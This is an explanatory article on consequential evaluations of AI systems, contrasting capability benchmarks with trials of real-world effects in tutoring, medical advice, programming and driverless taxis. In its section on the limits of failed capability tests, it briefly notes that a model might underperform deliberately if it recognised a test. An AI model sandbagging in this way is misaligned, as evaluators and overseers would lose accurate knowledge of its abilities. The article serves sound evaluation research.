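# Consequential evaluations: requiring evidence of an AI system's real-world effects before and after release

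## What is a consequential evaluation?

A consequential evaluation assesses the effects that an AI system's use has, or is likely to have, on people, organisations or society. The more common kind of AI testing establishes what a system can do. Suppose a chatbot tutors school pupils in mathematics. An engineer can give it a thousand fixed problems and count the correct answers. A researcher can watch pupils use it in a classroom and note whether they follow its hints or just press it for the solution. Both exercises are useful, but a head teacher deciding whether to keep the chatbot mostly wants a consequential evaluation, which would test whether pupils understand more mathematics at the end of the year than they would have without it.

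The thousand problems are a capability benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that testers use to score what a model can do and compare it with other models. The model is the trained program that turns a pupil's message into a reply. The system is what the pupil uses, which is the model together with its instructions, its filters and the website around it. One organisation may develop the model and another may deploy the system. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a test of this kind of tutor with 165 students in five UK secondary schools. Google was the developer because it built the LearnLM model, and Eedi was the deployer because the tutoring sessions ran on its mathematics platform.

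Many students use ChatGPT instead of a purpose-built tutor. ChatGPT runs on a general-purpose model, which can serve many uses, most of them unknown to its developer at release. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite figures of over 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. People of college age send nearly half of the messages, and more than a quarter of those messages relate to learning. OpenAI is both developer and deployer here, and much of the tutoring happens without a school having chosen it, so nobody is obviously placed to run the year-end comparison.

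### What "without it" means

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people without the system, or with the tool they would otherwise have used. Nobody can observe it directly. Researchers usually approximate it by giving the system to a randomly chosen group and comparing them with the rest.

*One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year trial of this sort in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Randomly assigned students used Khan Academy, a site with online lessons and exercises, and its AI tutor Khanmigo during their existing remedial mathematics sessions. Students assigned to the tutor rose by an average of 1.3 percentile ranks in the national mathematics rankings each term, or between 0.06 and 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. On a bell-shaped curve, a gain of 0.08 standard deviations takes a student from the middle to about the 53rd percentile. The implied effect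 of a full year of active participation was larger, at up to 0.14 standard deviations. A school that gives the tutor to everyone should expect something like the smaller figure, since it averages over the students who use the tutor and those who barely do.

These gains are similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI. So the exercises and chatbot together seem to have helped modestly, but the chatbot itself may have added little. Which finding matters depends on what the school would have done otherwise.

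How well an AI system works can matter little if people don't use it. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a trial of an AI reading tutor whose provider promised improvement with at least 30 minutes of use a week. The researchers hoped for two half-hour sessions, but most students would not use it. No benchmark score could have revealed this, because benchmarks test the system without students.

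Doing a task better is also different from learning from it. Contractor and Reyes ran a human uplift study, an experiment (usually randomised) that measures how access to AI changes what people achieve at a task. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. About half could use AI, with ChatGPT open on their computers and running the older GPT-4o model. Graders rated the AI group's essays 0.34 standard deviations higher, which could reflect learning or text that the chatbot wrote. The researchers therefore tested everyone without AI, immediately and a week later. The AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second. Students who had mostly made the chatbot write for them got higher ratings on their original essays, but not on the essays they wrote unaided a week later.

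Even an unaided test after a week comes well before the end of the school year. The LearnLM Team found that students with the AI tutor solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, against 60.7% for students with human tutors alone. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* summarises a trial of Tutor CoPilot, an AI assistant for human tutors, in which 66% of students passed a short end-of-lesson test, against 62% in the comparison group. The researchers did not design that trial to assess the tool's direct effect on end-of-year scores. Both results are early evidence about consequences, and neither shows how much of the gain lasts.

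### Orders of effects

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outputs from outcomes by dividing effects into three orders. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs. Second-order effects are the longer-term results that may follow from its deployment, and third-order effects are broader changes that may result from AI's role in society. For the tutor, a correct explanation of fractions is a first-order effect, and a pupil's better grasp of fractions next summer is a second-order effect. If a country trained fewer mathematics teachers because it relied on chatbots, that would be a third-order effect.

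They then match each order to the methods that can assess it. The table below uses their scheme but applies the typical questions to the tutor.

| Approach | Effects measured | Where the work happens | Typical question about the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | First-order | On a computer, without users | How often does it give the most accurate answer? |
| Testing and evaluation | First- and second-order | On a computer, in a laboratory, in real settings | Do pupils get any value from its explanations? |
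| Verification and validation | First- and second-order | On a computer, in a laboratory, in real settings | Does it coach without giving answers away, as the vendor claims? |
| Programme evaluation | Second- and third-order | In a laboratory and in real settings | Does it improve pupils' work, and how will teaching jobs change over time? |

Programme evaluation is the least familiar of these to most AI engineers. It is the established practice of judging whether a social programme, such as a job-training scheme, achieves its purpose. The Tennessee trial is an example.

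Schwartz and colleagues argue that methods further down this list support broader claims because they take in more context. They concede that such work is slower and more expensive than benchmarking, and that feedback from even thousands of people does not automatically add up to knowledge about society. For example, a hundred good school trials would not settle the question about teacher numbers.

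The scheme sorts effects by both how long they take and how far they spread, so some effects fit no category. If a pupil copies the tutor's wrong answer into an exam an hour later, the resulting harm is neither an output nor long-term. Papers also use the terms differently. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, use "secondary effects" for near-term impacts such as changes in workflow, while the 2025 paper used it for longer-term ones. A consequential evaluation should cover the exam mistake, whatever order of effect it is considered, because it affected a person who used the system.

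### An earlier version: three layers

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts evaluations into three layers by what the evaluator examines. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, the human interaction layer covers the people who use it, and the systemic impact layer covers the larger structures around it, such as the economy or the natural environment.

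In the case of misinformation, a capability test can show that a system tends to produce false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on who is using the system and how the application presents its output, so evaluators have to study people. Whether public trust in shared media then suffers depends on other factors too, including whether fact-checkers exist. Similarly, if an AI tutor makes arithmetic mistakes, confident pupils may catch them while struggling pupils absorb them, and the damage to the class depends partly on whether a teacher checks the work.

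The Google DeepMind researchers stress that evaluators can work on all the layers at once rather than in sequence. They surveyed the safety evaluations they knew of in October 2023 and found that most were at the capability layer.

The layers do not correspond exactly to the orders of effect. A pupil's learning over a year is a second-order effect, and it probably belongs to the human interaction layer, which includes studies that follow users over time. But Weidinger and colleagues include small local systems in systemic impact, so they count changes in how one hospital provides care, and presumably would also count changes in how one school teaches. They use "AI system" to mean a model, perhaps with further training and filters, that is ready for someone to build into a product. For a consequential evaluation, the product matters more because that is what the pupils use.

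### Consequential validity is a different idea

"Consequential" already had a technical meaning in educational testing, which is easy to confuse with its meaning here. The older idea comes from Samuel Messick, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service in the United States. *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (Messick, 1979) separated the scientific question of whether a test measures what its users think it measures from the question of whether people should use it for a proposed purpose, which requires weighing the likely social consequences.

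Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), brought both under construct validity, which concerns whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. On this view, judging a test includes judging the consequences of its use, intended or not. But bad consequences do not by themselves make a test invalid. Suppose a school uses a mathematics test full of long word problems to assign pupils to a remedial class. If weak readers who can do the mathematics are placed there, the fault lies in the test and counts against its validity. If the pupils placed there cannot do the mathematics, and the class does not help them, Messick would treat that as a problem of social policy.

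Messick did not want "consequential validity" to be a separate type of validity, but later writers on AI have mostly treated it as one. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, uses the term for the feedback between a measure and the world. The way people define a measure changes how they use it, and teachers, for example, start teaching to the test. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define it as concern with the consequences of measurement, and their examples include burnout among data labelers.

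The consequential validity of a tutoring benchmark concerns the benchmark's effects. Developers may train their models to it, for example, and schools may buy whichever tutor ranks first. A consequential evaluation of the tutor examines the tutor's effects on pupils. Schwartz and Waters blur this distinction when they explain consequential validity as what happens downstream when people use the tools. Consequential validity does apply to a consequential evaluation once a decision depends on the result. If a ministry licensed tutors on year-end test scores, deployers would have a reason to coach pupils for that test, and the ministry would have to ask Messick's question about its own evaluation.

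Educational testers have not set much of an example. *Where my social justice warriors at* (2019), published by the National Council on Measurement in Education, describes a review of 1,007 articles from 1999 to 2008 in which the reviewers found none that focused on consequential validity.

### Other names for similar work

"Consequential evaluation" has no settled definition, and neither do most of its neighbours. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024), a study of how companies and governments test large AI models, found no agreed terminology or set of methods. The terms a reader is likely to meet overlap a lot:

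- Real-world AI evaluation, which Schwartz and Waters define as measuring "what actually happens when people use AI systems in everyday workflows", at a scale that lets patterns emerge. This is probably the nearest synonym, though it leaves out forecasts.
- Sociotechnical safety evaluation, the term of Weidinger and colleagues. It includes capability tests and concentrates on harm, so a tutor's benefits would get less attention.
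- Social impact evaluation. The framework that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises under this heading takes in model design and infrastructure, and so some costs that arise before any pupil logs in.
- Downstream impact evaluation, a looser label. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, complain that static benchmarks and short-term tests reveal little about downstream impact, and call for ongoing evaluation with a basis in law.
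- AI impact assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (2024) describes it as an evaluation that organisations perform to identify and address potential risks. It is usually a documented forecast.
- Human uplift research, which is one method among several. Safety researchers sometimes class it as capability evaluation, particularly when the task is a harmful one and they want to know how much help a model could give.
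- Post-release monitoring, or post-market monitoring in product regulation: the systematic collection of evidence about a system's use and effects once people have access to it.

An "open-world evaluation" differs from a consequential evaluation because its purpose is to find out what an AI can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) uses the term for long, messy tasks in real settings. In one example, the developer Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had the AI model Claude manage a small office shop with real customers and money. A consequential evaluation of the same shop would look at what happened to the customers and to whoever would otherwise have run it.

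### Forecasts, measurements and duties

Some consequential evaluations are forecasts and others are measurements. Before an AI tutor's release, its deployer can only estimate the effects of a year of use from capability tests, small trials and experience with comparable technology. After release, people can measure the actual effects. Messick considered both potential and actual consequences when judging a test. He had "some trepidation" about forecasting, but included it because anticipating likely effects tells people where to look for them later. An evaluation can also involve both. A pilot in five schools before general release measures the effects in those schools, but any claim about the rest of the country is still a forecast. That forecast depends on the pilot's external validity, which is whether its results hold for other people and settings.

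Whether anyone is required to carry out such an evaluation is a separate question. OpenAI has developed a Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu in Estonia and a Stanford research centre to track how learning with AI changes over time. According to Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026), the suite tracks persistence, motivation and creative problem-solving, among other things. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* reports that a randomised trial is under way to validate the suite. Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes a large randomised trial that Tartu is running with Stanford and OpenAI inside Estonia's national programme for AI in schools, whose organisers planned the evaluation from the start.

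This serious work is close to what the head teacher wanted. But a company that studies its own product voluntarily can narrow the study or end it, and its competitors do not have to do one. Existing laws impose some duties to assess or monitor AI systems. To require the year-end comparison for every tutoring chatbot, legislators would have to decide who runs it, who pays for it, which outcome counts, when the results are due, and what happens to a chatbot that does not help.

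## How far do capability scores predict consequences?

Capability scores carry some information about consequences but don't predict them reliably. If they did, few people would pay for a two-year trial like the one in Tennessee schools, since a benchmark takes only hours to run. In experiments with office workers, for example, people finished tasks sooner when they had newer models. But chatbots that could name the right illness about 95% of the time on their own helped members of the public no more than a search engine did, and experienced programmers took longer with AI tools whose models did well on programming tests. In both cases, what happens between a model having an ability and that ability affecting somebody explains the result.

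### From a capability to its effects

A chatbot that can recognise a brain haemorrhage from a description of the symptoms helps nobody until a person with those symptoms has access to it and decides to ask it. The person must then describe the headache well enough for the chatbot to recognise the haemorrhage. They must also believe the answer and go to hospital. Safeguards can change the result, for instance if the developer has trained the chatbot to refuse medical questions. Other people also adapt. If chatbots send thousands of people with migraines to emergency departments, staff may start to take less notice of anyone who arrives on a chatbot's advice.

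The same chain applies to harm, and a rough formula helps to keep track of it:

*harm = (users × risky uses per user × chance of harm per use × severity) − harm that would have occurred anyway*

The number of users depends on who gets access, and the number of risky uses depends on what those users want to do. The chance of harm per use depends on how well people use the capability, whether anyone acts on the output and whether a safeguard intervenes. Adaptation can change any of the terms. The subtracted term is the harm that would have happened without the system, and if it is larger than the harm that happens with the system, the system prevents more harm than it causes. A capability score is incomplete evidence about the chance of harm per use and doesn't measure the other terms.

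Suppose Model A's scam emails fool 60% of test readers and Model B's fool 30%, so A looks twice as dangerous. The invented figures below cover a year of use.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test readers fooled | 60% | 30% |
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Scam emails per user | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance that an email causes a loss | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Average loss | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Total losses | £200,000 | £1,000,000 |
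| Losses the scammers would have caused anyway | £150,000 | £600,000 |
| Harm due to the model | £50,000 | £400,000 |

The test is a good one here, because A's emails really are twice as likely to work as B's. But A does only an eighth as much harm as B, because its developer checks customers' identities and closes scammers' accounts, whereas anyone can download B and remove its filters. The score would matter a lot if scammers used A as heavily as B, because total losses from A would then be £2 million.

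The terms in the formula affect one another. A more accurate medical chatbot may make fewer mistakes per conversation but more in total, because it attracts more users and people with more serious health problems. For most systems, several of the terms are unknown, so the formula is better for spotting missing evidence than for producing an estimate.

### Medical advice

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured the middle of this chain in a randomised trial, released as a preprint in 2025 and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the design. Doctors wrote detailed scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to A&E. Some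 used a chatbot, while a control group used other sources, mostly search engines.

The trial had 1,298 participants and three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly, according to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026). People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the models alone chose the right course of action about 56% of the time, against about 44% for people using them. The control group identified the condition more than 40% of the time, significantly more often than the chatbot users, and was no worse at choosing a course of action.

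The chatbots sometimes gave wrong or misleading information, but communication seems to have been the bigger problem. People often did not know which details mattered, or gave them a little at a time. Two participants described symptoms of the same type of brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, both mentioning a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One said the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o advised immediate medical attention. The other called it a terrible headache, and GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room. Some participants also ignored correct diagnoses.

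Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) broke down the 61-percentage-point drop in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*. Accuracy fell from 95% to 83% when patients rather than doctors worded a single message to the model, and to 64% when the exchange became a conversation. They attribute the remaining drop, to 34%, to what happens after the chatbot answers, since the user makes the final decision. A benchmark built from realistic conversations could therefore have revealed about half of the gap, but researchers can only find the other half by observing what people do. Raman and colleagues caution that these numbers come from one trial and may not generalise.

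Existing benchmarks mostly miss even the effects they could measure. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (2026), a review from November, found that every reusable benchmark in its field tested only a single exchange. Only one benchmark's developers had verified their scoring method.

The Oxford trial is limited because its models were state of the art in late 2024 and its participants were acting out illnesses they did not have. Exam-style tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the urgency of a case correctly 70.1% of the time when the message read like a patient's and 63.6% when it read like an exam question. No patients took part, so the study measured only the models' own performance.

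Better product design may recover some of the lost accuracy. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google study of 13,917 Fitbit app users who discussed their own symptoms with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions with different instructions. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and reflected the basic performance of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other four asked for more information before finishing their diagnosis and were 27.6% more accurate on average. For this comparison, a version was right if its five possible diagnoses included the one the participant reported getting from a clinician.

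A benchmark score for the underlying model would not have distinguished these versions. But the study measured the accuracy of the chatbot's list, not what people did with it, so its results are relevant only to the half of the Oxford gap that arose in conversation.

In a trial in Kenya, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They randomly gave about half of 103 clinical officers an AI tool that checked their notes. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor. The tool used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026).

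Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert, and rated its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. Those who had the tool also wrote better notes and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, against 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, which is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

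One clinical officer told Michigan Public that the tool helped her catch a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Cases like this can be real and important but too rare to show up in a trial's average.

### Programming

Effects might be easier to infer from scores in programming, because tests can check whether code works. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with 16 experienced developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of 246 tasks. When allowed to use AI, the developers mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI features, using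 Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These tools were at the frontier between February and June 2025.

The developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Even afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut the time by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut, and machine-learning experts a 38% cut.

Screen recordings showed that when the developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They already knew their projects well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. In preliminary tests on some of these projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone could often write the core of a solution, but it typically left out required documentation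 or tests. A benchmark that only checks whether the code runs might count such work as a success.

Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from these developers to people starting small new projects or working on unfamiliar code. The choice of tasks may also have affected the results. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalled holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

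This problem got much worse in METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR 2026). With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others.

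Other evidence suggests larger gains but has no comparison group. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates, possibly because they knew how far the developers in the first trial had misjudged their own speed. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), writing for METR in July, infers that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, on standard economic assumptions and if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. Epoch AI points out that estimates based on the volume of work are difficult in general because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different, so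 the time needed to reproduce all of their output by hand overstates the time they saved.

AI probably speeds up many developers now, but nobody has measured well by how much. The 2025 result is poor evidence about the tools of late 2026, though it is still good evidence that benchmark results, expert forecasts and users' own impressions can all be wrong in the same direction.

### Where better models did have larger effects

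Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that benchmarks alone predict downstream impacts poorly. But two experiments by the Yale economist Ali Merali show that general progress in models can improve people's work fairly predictably.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or with none. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators worked 12.3% faster and earned grades 0.18 standard deviations higher. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others. Merali (2025) reports on more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models. Each year of model progress reduced the time per task by about 8%.

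In the second experiment, access to any model raised quality grades by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Newer and larger models did not raise them further, even though the work these models produced on their own kept improving. Merali attributes this to people stopping once the work is good enough. The gains in earnings per minute were also much smaller for tasks that involved several steps with other software, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Extrapolating from model progress would therefore have roughly predicted the gains in speed, but not the quality of the work.

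These experiments used training compute and release dates as predictors instead of benchmark scores, though these measures tend to correlate with the scores. Tasks in the later experiment took about 26 minutes on average, and participants used a simple chat window. Capability probably predicts effects best when, as here, the task resembles a test, the user can pass on much of the output unchanged, and the result is available immediately. The Kenyan clinics met none of these conditions.

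### The case for capability tests

Capability tests are fast and cheap, and anyone with access to a new model can ask it the same questions that earlier models were asked. They need no control group, so they still work when people refuse to give up AI for an experiment. Evaluators can run them before release, when the model has not yet hurt anyone. A developer that releases several models a year could not run a trial like the Kenyan one for each of them.

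Success on a test is also strong evidence. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that when a model completes a task, such as identifying a class of security flaws, evaluators know it can do at least that much. Precautions must at minimum cover what the model has already done. This holds whatever typical users do with the model, since a single capable attacker may be enough to cause harm.

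Evaluators cannot wait for outcome data to assess the risk of rare catastrophes. The Kenyan researchers analysed more than 9,000 patients and could not determine whether the tool changed an outcome that affected 2% of them. No trial could directly measure a one-in-a-million chance that a user causes a deadly epidemic, and data from an actual epidemic would come too late to prevent it.

### How much of the case survives

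Success is much stronger evidence of a capability on some tests than on others. A model may have seen the questions and answers during training, a problem known as contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes that current scores reflect both memorisation and real generalisation. The problem is worst for published question sets. A model that finds a previously unknown flaw in real software can't have memorised the answer.

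People also read too much into genuine scores. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examine GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. They find that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions of this kind in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to claims about specialised science in general, and largely fails to support claims about graduate-level reasoning.

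Models are harder to compare once a benchmark is saturated, meaning the best models score so highly that further gains no longer represent much progress. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports a score of 97.4% for Gemini on US medical licensing questions. Another model could score at most 2.6 points higher, however much better it is at medicine. Schwartz and colleagues add that relying on leaderboards can lead developers to optimise models for the test at the expense of reliability elsewhere.

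Failures are much weaker evidence of what a model can do than successes. A low score doesn't set an upper limit on a model's abilities, because evaluators may not have found the best way to use it. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of a certain type of software flaw in one benchmark. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. A model might also underperform deliberately if it recognised the test.

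Barnett and Thiergart think that testing could in principle rule out misuse of an existing model, if evaluators were better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Evaluators can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, but they lose much of that advantage if someone steals the model or its developer lets anyone download it. Even a thorough test of today's model would not reliably predict its successor's abilities, because a dangerous capability may appear without the weaker warning signs evaluators were watching for.

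A lower bound on capability is not a lower bound on harm, because nobody may use the capability, or safeguards may stop everyone who tries. Suppose a model can guide a novice through a biological attack that would kill a million people. If the chance that someone succeeds who would have failed without the model is one in 10,000 each year, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year. If the chance is one in ten million, it is 0.1. The capability test justifies taking the danger seriously in both cases, but its result would be the same. Human uplift studies and evidence about access and safeguards can narrow the range, though probably not to a single figure.

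Missed diagnoses and wasted working hours are common enough to count, and researchers can often measure them within months, starting with a small group, so the argument that nobody can wait for outcomes does not apply to these harms. An excellent score for a medical chatbot is a good reason to run a trial with patients, and the Oxford results suggest that skipping the trial would be a mistake.

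## Which consequences should be measured, and compared with what?

A trial of a medical chatbot needs an outcome to measure and an alternative to compare the chatbot with. Correct diagnoses are an obvious outcome, but the chatbot might also make patients less anxious, or stop some of them from seeing a doctor. A chatbot that does better than no help may still do worse than a search engine. Researchers have no standard list of outcomes or comparisons, and different choices can lead to opposite findings.

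### The main groups of outcomes

Existing lists of consequences tend to cover harms and risks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) cites one review, of 172 papers, that sorted AI harms into five categories, and another that found 13 categories of systemic risk. Even if an evaluation based only on these lists showed that a system was harmless, it could not show that the system was worth having.

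The table below gives one example of an indicator for each of eight groups of outcomes. Each indicator can move in either direction.

| Outcome | Possible indicator | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | Injury crashes per million miles | Fewer crashes than human drivers have | New kinds of crash |
| Mental health | Change in score on a depression questionnaire over six months | Support for people without a therapist | Dependence or worse symptoms |
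| Learning and skill | Score on a test without AI, months later | Better understanding | Loss of skills people stop practising |
| Work and pay | Pay per hour, counting time spent checking AI output | Higher earnings | More work for the same pay |
| Discrimination and access | Difference between groups in how many eligible people get a service | Help for people whom the old service missed | Wrongful refusals concentrated in one group |
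| Security | Successful break-ins per 1,000 organisations per year | Defenders fix flaws sooner | Attackers succeed more often |
| Public information | Share of people who answer factual questions about an election correctly | Better-informed voters | More false beliefs |
| Energy use | Electricity per completed task, and in total | Less energy than the old method | Higher total demand |

Physical safety is probably the easiest of these to measure. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in four US cities. Per mile, Waymo's driverless taxis had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes. According to Carrier Management (2026), the taxis had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles.

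Effects on mental health are harder to measure than car crashes. People mostly agree on what a crash is, serious crashes leave records, and Waymo knows how far its cars drove. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, point out that the psychological effects of over-relying on a chatbot come from many interactions over time rather than any single output. Schwartz and Waters note that a term like "self-harm" also appears in public health campaigns, so counting alarming words in transcripts doesn't solve the problem. An evaluator would have to follow users for months, and would need a good comparison group because people who are already unwell may use chatbots more.

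An indicator can also be accurate and still miss the effect that matters. Schwartz and Waters cite a workplace study in which generative AI added work, though managers might have presumed it would save time. Employees handled more tasks at once and took on broader jobs, so measuring the time per task would have made the tool look better than it was. Similarly, a service may succeed equally often for speakers of two dialects even though one group has to rephrase every question three times. Schwartz and Waters therefore want to record the extra work that some groups do to get comparable results.

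### From a worry to a measurement

CIRCLE (Contextualize, Identify, Represent, Compare, Learn and Extend) is a six-stage method for turning a worry into a measurement. The running example is a school whose staff worry that teachers and students will rely too much on a chatbot. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, describes the classroom tasks in more detail.

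1. Contextualize: School leaders, teachers and the community say what they hope for and what worries them. Evaluators turn this into a construct, which is a clear definition of the thing to measure. Here it is that people might let the chatbot make judgements they should make themselves. The result is a context brief.
2. Identify: Evaluators decide what evidence would reveal over-reliance and design tasks to produce it. In one task, students aged 14 to 16 take a grammar and vocabulary quiz through the AI tool. The result is an evaluation design plan.
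3. Represent: A large and varied group of people do the tasks, while scripted chatbot sessions can run alongside. Evaluators also recruit people who don't use AI, and can give their responses extra weight so that enthusiasts don't dominate. An execution plan sets out who takes part and how.
4. Compare: Evaluators read the logs and answer yes-or-no questions about each student. For example, did the student accept it when the AI marked a correct answer wrong? They can then add up the answers across classrooms. The result is a findings report.
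5. Learn: Evaluators discuss the findings with the people who raised the worry, and write them up in plain language. A school might respond by making teachers review every AI-generated quiz. The result is an insights brief.
6. Extend: The school and district monitor reliance and learning as the chatbot, the curriculum and the students change. What they find feeds into a new first stage. The result is a monitoring plan.

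This could most easily go wrong at the fourth stage. A student who asks the AI whether an answer is right may be dependent on it or may just be careful. Briggs and colleagues treat occasional checking as reasonable and routine deference as over-reliance, so one yes-or-no question can't separate the two. The share of the AI's wrong corrections that students accept is probably a better measure. But a figure of 70% means little without a comparison. If students accept 80% of a teacher's wrong corrections, the chatbot hasn't made them more deferential.

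CIRCLE, a proposal presented at a 2026 conference, has not yet been tried in the field, and Briggs and colleagues call the classroom case hypothetical. Both groups of researchers belong to a forum at Virginia State University that is developing a "testing sandbox", where large panels of remote participants would use commercial AI systems. CIRCLE acknowledges that many teams could not sustain such work alone.

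The closest thing to a trial is a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose evaluation plan Schwartz and Waters helped to write. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven AI applications. The tasks were to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals and plan travel. These stood in for more serious risks. For example, a leaked plot twist represented a leak of private or dangerous information.

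NIST (2025) had annotators assess 508 of the resulting dialogues and gave testers questionnaires. For example, after planning a meal, a tester rated how likely they were to cook it. This is closer to real use than a benchmark, but it measures what testers intended to do, and nobody checked what they ate.

### Compared with what?

Suppose a school with 100 pupils is considering a new AI tutor. The invented figures below are average marks on an end-of-year test that pupils take without AI.

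| | No AI tutor | Older AI tutor | New AI tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 confident pupils | 60 | 65 | 66 |
| 20 struggling pupils | 40 | 42 | 34 |
| All 100 pupils | 56 | 60.4 | 59.6 |

The new tutor raises the average by 3.6 marks compared with no tutor, but lowers it by 0.8 compared with the older tutor. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 3.6-mark gain to a school that already has the older tutor.

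The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to replace a model needs to compare the new model with the previous one, though both could be worse than having no model. For medical advice at home, a search engine is a sensible baseline, and the chatbots in the Oxford trial might have looked useful if the control group had had no help. A human professional is the natural baseline for a hospital that wants to replace staff, but is too demanding a baseline for a patient who can't get an appointment. Most systems have users in several of these situations, so an evaluator should ask users what they would have done without the system.

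An evaluation of the driverless taxis can depend heavily on who is in the baseline. The IIHS president said that human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy", and such drivers contribute to the human crash rate. The headline in Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low". The average driver is still a reasonable baseline if the taxis replace average drivers, but for a passenger who would otherwise have taken a bus, the taxi should be compared with the bus.

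Results also vary by location. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA cautions that the smaller advantage in San Francisco may just reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

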